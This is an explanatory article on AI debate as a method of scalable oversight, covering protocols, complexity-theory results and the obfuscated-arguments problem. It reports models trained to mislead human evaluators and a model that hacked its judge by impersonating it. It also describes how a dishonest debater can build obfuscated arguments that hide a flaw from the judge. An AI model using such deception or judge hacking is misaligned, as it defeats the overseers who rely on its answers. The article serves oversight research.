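# Structured debate between AI models as a method of oversight: limited rounds, required new reasoning and tracked confidence

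## What a structured debate is and what it is for

Structured debate is a method of supervising AI in which models argue over an answer so that a less able or less informed judge, either a person or a weaker model, can decide whether it is right. It belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the basic idea in *AI safety via debate* while at OpenAI.

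The structured form adds three constraints. The debate ends after a set number of rounds, and each debater takes one turn per round. Each turn must add an argument, check or piece of evidence not already in the transcript. Before the debate and after each round, the judge or the debaters state the probability that they are right.

### The supervisor's problem

Developers train language models partly to produce outputs that raters approve of. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the people with a model whose judgments are used as the reward. Either way, the reward depends on what the rater believes. If the rater cannot check an answer, a false answer that looks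 right gets as much reward as a true one.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how standard RLHF training affected small models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs. Human evaluators judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators also missed more mistakes after training. In one of the reading set-ups, they accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests.

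These results depend partly on the time limits and, in the programming run, on a reward for simply passing the two easiest tests, which stood in for a hurried evaluator. More patient raters would probably have caught more errors, but patience does not help a rater who lacks the ability to see the error.

A machine rater does no better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. In their baseline run, the only training signal for correctness came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acting as judge. The reward kept rising while the accuracy of the answers peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained commentary impersonating the judge or an opponent. This is judge hacking, which means winning verdicts by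 exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. The researchers could detect it because they had an answer key that they had kept out of the training. On a task without a key, the rising reward would have looked like progress.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues proposed adding a second model with an incentive to expose the first. Both models see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making a limited number of short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner of this zero-sum game. Training uses self-play, in which a model plays both sides, as programs had recently done to master Go and chess.

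*AI Safety via Debate* gives the example of choosing a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply addresses the point on which the last one depended, without listing everything that bears on the choice. The judge, who might have struggled to weigh Alaska against Bali, only has to settle a small question about passports. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, gives a more technical toy example in which a debater claims to be able to reverse the one-way function on which Bitcoin relies. The opponent keeps pressing for specifics, and the debate ends when the judge runs the debater's code and it fails.

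The scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, the best strategy for both players is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A theorem from complexity theory supports the idea under idealised assumptions, but Irving and colleagues treated the claim as something to test in each setting.

Language models in 2018 could not argue well enough for such a test, so "AI safety via debate" used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater claimed the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing single nonzero pixels, four or six in total, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits better fitted those pixels. The judge had learned beforehand to recognise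 digits from randomly chosen pixels, with 59.4% accuracy from six pixels and 48.2% from four. When debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of images with six pixels and 85.2% with four, even though the liar could pick the most promising of nine false digits.

Much of the gain came from making the liar name a digit in advance. In a version without this rule, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, so it could change its lie as pixels were revealed. The honest debater's win rate then fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

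This experiment is weak evidence about debate between language models. Its debaters chose each move by searching 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so it did not show whether training would produce debaters that play this way. They also argued by revealing pixels, which cannot be false the way sentences can. Their advantage was an information gap, since they could see evidence that the judge could not. Irving and colleagues used this as a substitute for a capability gap, the case they cared about, in which the debaters are more able than the judge even though all may see the same material.

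Eight years later, *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) returned to the digits with trained models in place of search. The models earned reward for revealing few pixels and for adding pixels that changed the judge's mind. After 400 training steps, the judge correctly classified more than 98.5% of unseen images from an average of about 35 pixels. No model was assigned to lie, so the experiment tests whether training can find the relevant evidence more than whether honesty beats dishonesty.

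### Judged debate and consensus debate

The word "debate" has another meaning in AI research, which causes confusion. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a chatbot answer a question independently, read one another's answers and revise their own. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems reached 81.8%, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. Most researchers call this multi-agent debate, but consensus debate is a plainer name because the result comes from agreement or a vote. In judged debate, the models argue before a separate judge who gives the verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) treats only this form as a protocol for oversight.

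Consensus debate aims to get better answers from models that are all assumed to be trying to be right. A supervisor cannot assume this, because copies of one model may share an error or a motive to mislead, in which case their agreement doesn't show that their answer is right. According to Kenton and colleagues, later work also found consensus debate no better at reasoning than a majority vote over the same number of responses. *Debate or Vote* (2025) offers an explanation. In its mathematical model, an agent's belief in the correct answer stays the same on average from round to round, and nearly all the improvement comes from the vote.

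Judged debate has two uses. In training, the verdict becomes the reward, and the trained model can then answer without debating. Irving and colleagues had this use in mind. At answer time, models debate a particular answer that somebody needs to check, and no model learns from the result. Findings about one use do not necessarily apply to the other. Elasky and colleagues studied verdicts on the work of fixed models and warned that better verdicts need not produce better trained models. Kenton and colleagues found that the main benefit emerged only during training.

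### Where the three constraints come from

Judged debate has limited the number of statements since 2018. The demand for new reasoning comes mostly from consensus debate. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) introduced the term "degeneration of thought" for when a model settles on an answer and then produces nothing new when asked to reflect. It proposed making debaters oppose each other, tit for tat. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a comparison of consensus methods, includes one that encourages debaters to take distinct lines of reasoning so that they do not reinforce a shared error. Such encouragement is much weaker than a rule that rejects any turn that adds nothing new.

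Tracked confidence also comes largely from consensus debate. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) lists methods that weight each debater's claims by stated confidence and methods that use confidence to decide whether to hold a debate. It also lists studies of whether debating improves calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the speaker is right. Judged debate has used the judge's confidence instead. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman (2023) described a scheme in which a judge who is 75% sure of one side gives that debater a small reward and the other a small penalty. A judge who has not heard a satisfactory case can stay at 50%, however well one side performed.

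Some protocols come close to combining limited rounds, required new reasoning and tracked confidence. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025), debaters give their reasoning, an answer and a confidence score in each of three rounds. But there is no judge, the most confident debater's answer wins, and no rule requires debaters to add anything new. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) has a judge, who reports a probability for each debater and must decide within a maximum number of rounds. No published test appears to combine all three constraints in a protocol meant for oversight, so the case for combining them has to rest on evidence about the separate parts.

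### A protocol step by step

A generic structured debate runs like this:

1. The supervisor sets a question and says what would make an answer right.
2. The debaters take up positions. Either each defends an assigned answer, one of which is false, or a proposer gives an answer of its own choosing and a critic assesses or attacks it.
3. Each debater reasons in private. In Kenton and colleagues' version neither the judge nor the opponent sees this reasoning.
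4. The judge records a probability that the answer is right. The debaters may record theirs too.
5. The debaters take their public turns, one after another or simultaneously, often under a word limit.
6. The judge, or a separate checker, disregards or penalises any turn that only repeats what the transcript already contains.
7. After each round the judge, and any debater who gave a probability earlier, updates it. The debate stops at the round limit.
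8. The judge gives a verdict. In training, the verdict turns into reward: Kenton and colleagues ask their judge eight times and pay the proposer the share *r* of votes in its favour and the critic 1 − *r*.

In this invented exchange, the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or 6. The proposer answers 37. The judge has not worked out the answer and puts the chance that 37 is right at 0.50.

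In round one the proposer explains how it got 37. It added the 25 multiples of 4 to the 16 multiples of 6, then subtracted the 4 multiples of 24, which it says are the numbers counted twice. The critic points out that 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6, so it is counted twice, but it isn't a multiple of 24, so the subtraction doesn't correct for it. The judge lowers its confidence to 0.25.

In round two, the proposer offers a parallel case. With 3 and 5, subtracting the multiples of 3 × 5 gives the correct count up to 15, which is seven. This argument is new and true, but it doesn't help because 3 and 5 have no common factor, while 4 and 6 do. The critic must also offer something new, and suggests testing the proposer's method on the numbers up to 24, where the judge can count by hand. The method gives 6 + 4 − 1 = 9, but there are only eight such numbers (4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 18, 20 and 24). The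 judge lowers its confidence in the proposer's answer to 0.03 and rejects it, without having found the correct answer, 33.

### Comparisons and measures

To test whether a second debater helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer before the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge then hears no case for the correct one. This makes consultancy a rather weak baseline. Elasky and colleagues use open consultancy, where the model argues for the answer it chose itself. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither side replies to the other, so any remaining advantage of debate comes from refutation.

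Judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is the simplest measure, but a judge who approves everything scores well on it when most answers are correct. The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Elasky and colleagues consider false approvals worse for training than false rejections, because a false approval rewards flawed reasoning, while a false rejection only withholds reward from a good answer.

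Two further measures combine both kinds of error. Write *TP* for right answers that the judge accepts, *FN* for right answers it rejects, *FP* for wrong answers it accepts and *TN* for wrong answers it rejects. The F1 score for right answers is 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), the score for wrong answers puts *TN* in place of *TP*, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is

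$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{N_{\text{right}} \times N_{\text{wrong}} \times N_{\text{accepted}} \times N_{\text{rejected}}}}$$

where the first two *N*s count the right and the wrong answers, and the other two count the answers that the judge accepts and rejects.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as their sign of reward hacking.

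Suppose a proposer gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Two imaginary judges would score as follows:

| Measure | Judge who accepts everything | Judge who accepts 70 right and 5 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| False approval rate | 100% | 25% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| MCC | 0 (by convention) | 0.58 |

On accuracy the two look almost alike, though the verdicts of the judge who accepts everything carry no information.

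Training usually aims to improve the accuracy of the proposer's own answers, which can change independently of the judge's scores. For example, a critic may persuade the judge to reject correct answers even as the proposer's answers keep improving. However, comparing final answers with a key doesn't detect when a proposer reached the right number by bad reasoning.

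## Why checking one step can settle a long argument

The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie can be proved for simplified games where the judge is an algorithm with limited time and the debaters play perfectly.

The theorem is possible because a false conclusion never follows by valid steps from true premises. A liar's argument must therefore contain at least one bad step, and the critic only has to find one. For this reason Irving and colleagues want a single exposed flaw to defeat an argument, however good the rest of it looks. They also want a debater who switches to a new argument to lose. Otherwise a liar could abandon each point as the critic refuted it, and the debate would never reach a conclusion.

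### The halving game

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting the primes below a very large number. Testing one number is quick, but there are too many to test them all. The proposer states a total, then separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. The judge checks only that the two counts add up to the total. If they do and the total is false, at least one of the counts must also be false. The critic picks the half it disputes, the proposer splits that half again, and they repeat this until a single number remains for the judge to test.

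Take the primes from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose the proposer claims seven.

| Halving | Range in dispute | Proposer's count | Proposer's counts for the halves | Half the critic disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 15–16 | 1 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

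After four small additions, the judge only has to decide whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so the critic wins. The proposer could have placed its extra prime at another number, such as 9, but it had to count some non-prime as prime. If the proposer had claimed six and counted honestly, the critic would have ended up disputing a true statement about one number, whichever halves it picked.

A range of *N* numbers takes log₂ *N* halvings to narrow to one number, which is 10 for 1,024 numbers, 20 for about a million and 30 for about a billion. The judge's work therefore hardly grows with the range, but the debaters' work does, because the critic needs to know the true counts to tell which half is wrong.

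The same game can check a long computation. The proposer gives the state of the machine at the midpoint and at the end, the critic says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, described the general pattern in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021): one debater has a tree of claims, and the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable critic ends up at a leaf with nothing wrong with it, the judge has some evidence that the whole tree is sound.

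### From NP to PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the question. Growth is polynomial if it is no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as its square, and problems with polynomial growth are usually considered feasible. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those where it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with a completed sudoku. A judge limited to polynomial time can therefore settle questions in NP if a single unopposed prover supplies a written solution.

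Now suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Seeing a good first move doesn't settle it, because a full written proof would need an answer to every possible defence, and the number of defences grows exponentially with the number of moves. But a computer can find the result with modest memory by trying lines of play one at a time and reusing the same space. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists think it is much larger than NP.

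With two players, nobody has to write out all the defences, because the opponent can simply play its best one. Irving and colleagues express a debate about a question *q* as

$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\ H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots)$$

where *H* is the judge's polynomial-time check. In words, there is an opening statement such that, for every reply, there is a further statement, and so on, after which the judge accepts. The proposer chooses the "there is" statements and the critic the "for every" ones. If the formula is true, the proposer can win against any critic. If it is false, the critic can win against any proposer.

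A textbook result shows that every PSPACE problem has a formula of this kind with a polynomial number of turns. So for any such problem, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) traces the study of such contests to work by Chandra and colleagues in 1981, long before the mathematics was used in AI safety.

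If a single prover only hands over a written solution, the judge can verify only problems in NP. A judge who can also question the prover with random challenges can verify anything in PSPACE, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. But the proof of that theorem requires the judge's standards to be stated in explicit mathematical form, and nobody has a formula for human judgement. Theorists instead model human judgement as a black box, or oracle, which answers any question without revealing how it reached the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that IP = PSPACE is false when computations can consult an oracle, but that a judge can still check efficiently when two provers compete.

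Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that if a result depends on thousands of human answers and a single wrong one could flip it, a judge with only one prover has to check them all. In a debate, a critic who knows which answer is wrong can point to it. Their own method works without a critic when the result would survive a small share of wrong answers, since the judge can then rely on spot checks. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) relies on a similar restriction. A critic is therefore most valuable when a few details decide the outcome, provided it can find them.

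### An honest strategy that a real model could follow

The 2018 theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues objected, in their work on doubly-efficient debate, that this permits protocols in which the honest debater can win only by searching through every possible solution. No real model could do that, so it would lose to a dishonest debater whose strategy took little computation. The theorem's guarantee that the truth wins may therefore be of no use for models that anyone could train.

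Their stricter terms therefore require the honest debater to win with not much more computation than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements also must not grow with the length of the task. These terms are much closer to the original claim about lying and refuting, because the honest debater is now the one with limited computation.

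One simple protocol is the halving game, played on the states of a computer program. A program with a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The weakness is that the judge must read the midpoint state in every round. If each state filled 50 pages, the judge would have to read about 1,000 pages.

Cross-examination gets around evasion by dishonest debaters. *Writeup* describes how Barnes, Christiano and colleagues came to it at OpenAI in late 2019, when they had people debate tricky physics problems before non-expert judges. In their early free-form debates, the honest side did not win reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on a question. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or changed what they meant.

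One debate was about an iceberg with an air bubble in it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, "its displacement increases", and the water spills over. If challenged, it could defend the claim about displacement by saying it meant the ice alone, and the claim about spilling by saying it meant the ice and the air together. No single reading supported both claims, but with 250 characters per argument, the honest debater had trouble explaining this to the judge.

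Under cross-examination, the honest debater can question a copy of its opponent as it was when it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't choose the meaning that best avoids the attack. If it answers consistently, the honest debater attacks whichever part of the argument that meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. People can't copy themselves, so one version for human debaters used teams of two, with each debater's partner out of the room. With a language model, asking the same model again with the later messages removed is enough.

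Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a very short protocol on this idea:

1. The proposer writes out every step of its computation.
2. The critic names one step that it says is wrong, and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking a person if it calls for human judgement.

Every step passes if the proposer is honest, but a false answer depends on at least one wrong step, which the critic can find by running the computation itself. In the table, which omits constant factors, *T* is the number of steps needed to solve the problem, *S* is the memory used and *l* is the length of one question to a human.

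| Protocol | Work for each honest debater | Work for the judge | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 proposal | no limit | polynomial | grows polynomially with *T* |
| Halving of program states | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | fixed number |
| Cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | fixed number |

With a long legal contract, for example, a human rater would see a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract was.

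Human judgement is noisy, which is a problem for the halving game. If each step of a simulation involves chance, a liar can choose outcomes that each look plausible but together lead to a final result that would almost never happen. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by having the proposer state, at each step, the probability that a human would answer yes. The two debaters then generate a random number together to decide which answer the computation uses, so neither can control the choice. If the critic challenges a probability, the judge polls human raters. In their example, a model reviewing the literature on caffeine and learning says there is a 3/4 chance that a rater would find a clear flaw in a certain study. The model wins the challenge if the share of raters who find one is close enough to 3/4.

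This version works only if the final answer is not too sensitive to small errors. If shifting the probabilities of individual human answers by a small amount *δ* can shift the probability of the final result by at most *K* × *δ*, the number of human judgements needed grows with *K*², but not with the length of the task. *K* is small for an average over many people's answers, but very large for whether an odd number of people said yes, because changing a single answer flips the result.

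A fixed number of human answers can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* = 1, the judge would need roughly 20 million to settle one challenge. The proof only requires the number to stay the same as tasks grow. A practical version could probably manage with far fewer answers, but the theorem doesn't show this.

Limiting the honest debater also restricts the protocols to arguments that a person could check from beginning to end, given enough time. On other problems, a dishonest debater may produce an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither debater can feasibly find.

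### How many bits the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort as debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits, from the question and transcript together, that the judge must inspect to be sure of deciding correctly when the honest debater plays its best strategy.

Any yes-or-no computation on a fixed number of input bits can be written as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. For a circuit of *s* gates, the judge needs at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

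The method is cross-examination again. For a circuit with a million gates, the proposer writes down the output value of every gate. The critic then names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. Naming one gate in a million takes 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The judge reads those 20 bits and three more, which are the values the proposer gave for that gate and its two inputs. If the proposer has written 1 for an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0, the proposer loses. The critic can also point to the final gate if its value contradicts the answer the proposer is defending. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit to the 23 the judge reads, so a trillion gates would take 43 bits.

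Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this to all the problems that debate can decide efficiently. Even when the procedure for reaching a verdict is long, the judge doesn't have to carry it out, because the proposer writes it out too and the critic points to a mistake in it. For a question of *n* bits, the judge then needs to read a number of bits proportional to log *n*, written O(log *n*). The problems a judge can decide by reading so few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed table of advice for each length of question.

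There is also a minimum number of bits the judge must read. A judge who reads *k* bits one at a time, choosing each location based on the bits already read, can reach fewer than 2*ᵏ* different locations. If every bit of a million-bit question can affect the answer, the judge therefore needs to read at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits.

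Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries, whatever the complexity of the problem. That figure seems more like a minimum than a guarantee. If the circuit for the judge's procedure grew with the cube of the question's length, their bound would be 63 bits. This is still tiny, but it leaves out the debaters' computing power, which is assumed to be unlimited, as in 2018, and the work of producing the million-line transcript. It also doesn't measure how long a person would take to check each step. A person can check an AND gate without background knowledge, but may have to read several surrounding pages to check one inference in a legal argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models show anything like this logarithmic growth.

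### What the theorems assume

All these results assume optimal play, or at least an honest debater who carries out its part of the protocol without mistakes. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and they find the second condition particularly worrying. Strictly speaking, the theorems show that a truthful strategy wins, whether or not a truthful debater is present. This gives a reason to expect that training for victory will produce a truthful debater, but training may not find that strategy. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models become honest and forget how to expose lies because they no longer practise it, so the first to start lying again wins.

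The judge also has to be right about the final step, and the liar has some control over which step that is. In a debate about how many primes there are from 1 to 128, a liar who overcounts by one could claim that the extra prime is 91, which many people mistake for a prime although it is 7 × 13. A judge who makes that mistake would reach a false verdict even if all seven halvings were done correctly. A judge who gets 99% of steps right on average may still be fooled, because the liar can look for a step in the other 1%.

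Irving and colleagues raise a related doubt about judges who don't know the subject. They imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, where the debate narrows to an inference of roughly this form: X is the left adjoint of Y, Y is unique, left adjoints are unique, so X is unique. A judge can see that this follows without knowing what a left adjoint is. They expected the example to make readers uneasy, which is reasonable because that judge would not notice a hidden ambiguity in one of the terms.

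Finally, the question has to break into parts whose answers determine the answer to the whole. Counting questions do, because the counts for the parts add up to the total. Many real judgements instead weigh several kinds of weak evidence, none of it decisive alone. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, work out which decompositions are safe when the critic doesn't know where the error is.

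In their example, a proposer defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most of the published papers support it. Suppose it claims that two thirds do. If at most half really do, at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those on the proposer's list, are falsely listed as supporting it. A critic who checks one listed paper at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim. But if the proposer claims that exactly 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption, one false listing is enough to overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues let the critic win by showing that an argument is this fragile. Under their rules, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every individual question, whatever the opponent does.

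The number of runs needed to catch a lie rises steeply with depth. Li and colleagues write *ρ* for the sensitivity of each decomposition, which is 4 in the two-thirds example. If the debate goes down *d* levels, the critic's chance of ending at a false claim may be as low as 1 in *ρᵈ*. With three levels this is 1 in 64, so a supervisor would need about 190 runs for a 95% chance of catching the lie. This is still far better than examining everything, since splitting each claim into 99 sub-claims over three levels produces 970,299 at the bottom. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better while it treats human judgement as a black box.

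### What a limit on rounds costs

Debate can settle any question in PSPACE if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, but a fixed number of turns limits it to one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that starts at P and lies within PSPACE. A single statement with no reply corresponds to NP, and each further turn adds one level. Most theorists believe that the levels are all different, so a fixed limit on rounds probably leaves some questions that debate can't settle, however well the debaters argue.

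Settling a dispute in fewer rounds means more work for the judge in each. In the halving game, three rounds can only narrow a dispute by a factor of eight. To get from a million items to one in three rounds, the proposer would have to split each range into 100 parts, and the judge would have to check sums of 100 numbers instead of two. Cross-examination needs only one exchange, but the proposer must commit to its entire argument in advance, and the critic must be able to search it.

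A more capable judge can also decide a debate in fewer rounds. Irving and colleagues note that two statements are enough to find the best holiday destination if the judge can correctly compare any two places, because the second debater only has to name a better one. The number of rounds a debate needs therefore depends on how large a step the judge can check. Experiments are needed to show how much extra rounds help actual judges.

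If the debate reaches its limit too early, the judge is left with a claim that is still too big to check. Irving and colleagues would let a debater argue that the question can't be settled in the time available, but the debater would have to prove it. In a debate limited to 100 moves about who wins a certain game, the proposer could say that the game will last longer than that. The two then play, with the critic trying to win quickly and the proposer trying to hold out. If the critic wins within 100 moves, the proposer's claim fails. The judge has to set the standard for such claims carefully, since debate is useless if "nobody can know" always wins. Developers would soon notice if debaters always said a question couldn't be settled, but they might miss a debater that answered confidently when it should have said so, if its opponent couldn't win by objecting.

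## When the honest debater cannot find the error

The halving game only works if the critic can tell which half of a false claim is wrong. A liar who chooses how to divide the claim can sometimes make this impossible. For example, suppose a number hundreds of digits long is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The liar claims it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into two ranges and says neither contains a factor. The critic knows the liar is wrong about at least one range. To say which, it would need to know something about the factors, and finding them would take an ordinary computer far too long by any known method.

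Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments in *Debate update* (2020). Both debaters know such an argument is flawed, but it is so long and has so few flaws that neither can find one. The factoring example itself did not worry Barnes and Christiano much, because an honest debater could probably explain to the judge why that particular argument is suspicious. They were more concerned that people debating physics problems could produce obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones.

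### Physics arguments with a hidden flaw

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could argue for a wrong answer to every physics question they had been studying and make the mistake hard to find. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument splits a wrong answer into simpler claims, then splits those again. At the early splits, nobody could tell which claim contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than checking every claim.

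Honest arguments had much the same structure. Two of them contained about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about the lowest-level claims was small, with one giving a probability of about 100% and the other 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a small point of physics, which is hard for someone who doesn't know the subject.

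The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the mistakes in the flawed arguments. The examples are therefore better evidence that debaters get stuck than that no expert could have found the flaws.

Barnes and Christiano also described how to build these arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and that the subclaim implies its answer, then defends each of these points in the same way. Eventually it either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

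The recipe is easiest to see in formal logic. Suppose *F* is false and *A* is a statement that neither debater can settle. The liar makes two claims:

- *A* is true.
- If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

Suppose the liar supports a false conclusion with two claims, that *A* is true and that if *A* is true, the conclusion is true. Exactly one of them is false, the first if *A* is false and the second if *A* is true, but finding out which means settling *A*. The liar can split each claim again using another unsettled statement. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims and exactly one is false.

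### One bad step in 10,000

If the critic can't point to the error, the judge could check steps at random, but this works badly when there are few errors. The table compares two arguments of 10,000 steps.

| Steps checked at random | Chance of finding an error if 1 step is wrong | Chance of finding an error if 500 steps are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 100 | 1% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 10% | over 99.9% |
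| 9,500 | 95% | 100% |

Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and the judge starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that one of them is wrong. After checking 100 steps without finding an error, the judge should lower that estimate only to 49.7%. Checking every step doesn't necessarily help either, because a judge who wrongly rejects one sound step in 100 would flag about 100 sound steps along with the bad one.

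The judge also can't solve this problem by giving one side the burden of proof. If the proposer wins whenever the critic fails to locate an error, a dishonest proposer can win with an obfuscated argument. If the critic can win by saying that there is an error somewhere, a dishonest critic can defeat any long correct argument. An honest proposer might try to convince the judge that the critic would have found an error if there were one. But its reasons may be hard to put into words, for example if they rest on a feel for which approaches to a physics problem turn out messy.

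Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors, or if it would fail only when many of its steps were wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified with either kind of argument. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check at every step.

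In complexity theory, the loss is large. If debaters had unlimited computing power, debate with cross-examination could settle problems in NEXP, where even a written solution may be exponentially long. Barnes and Christiano thought that if debaters were limited to polynomial time, debate could be trusted only for problems in MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may use random numbers. A single prover can already settle those problems by giving the checker a written proof.

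### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making the proposer write out its whole argument, which rules out arguments too long to write. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a different solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The critic, called the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, without finding the error. The proposer, called the prover, then has to show that one of those probabilities is wrong.

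In the version of July 2026, the debate runs like this:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small opening reward if it matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also lists subclaims that would settle the question.
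3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from those probabilities picks one combination, which implies an answer to the question. The prover gains if this answer differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debate continues on that subclaim from step 2, using the estimator's probability for it.
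6. At the last level, a person judges the remaining claim, and this judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise at every level, so a prover that catches a lie late gains more than it lost earlier.

Suppose the question is whether most of nine trials found that a drug works, and that six of them did. The prover truthfully says yes. Let the stakes be 1/9 for the opening, 1/3 for the consistency check in step 4 and 1 for the human judgement. The table gives the prover's average reward for three ways the estimator could play.

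| Estimator's play | Opening | Consistency check | Human judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.111 | 0 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Says 20% at first, then honest about the trials | 0.022 | 0.267 | 0 | 0.289 |
| Says 20% at first, then doubts the trials to match | 0.022 | 0 | 0.267 | 0.289 |

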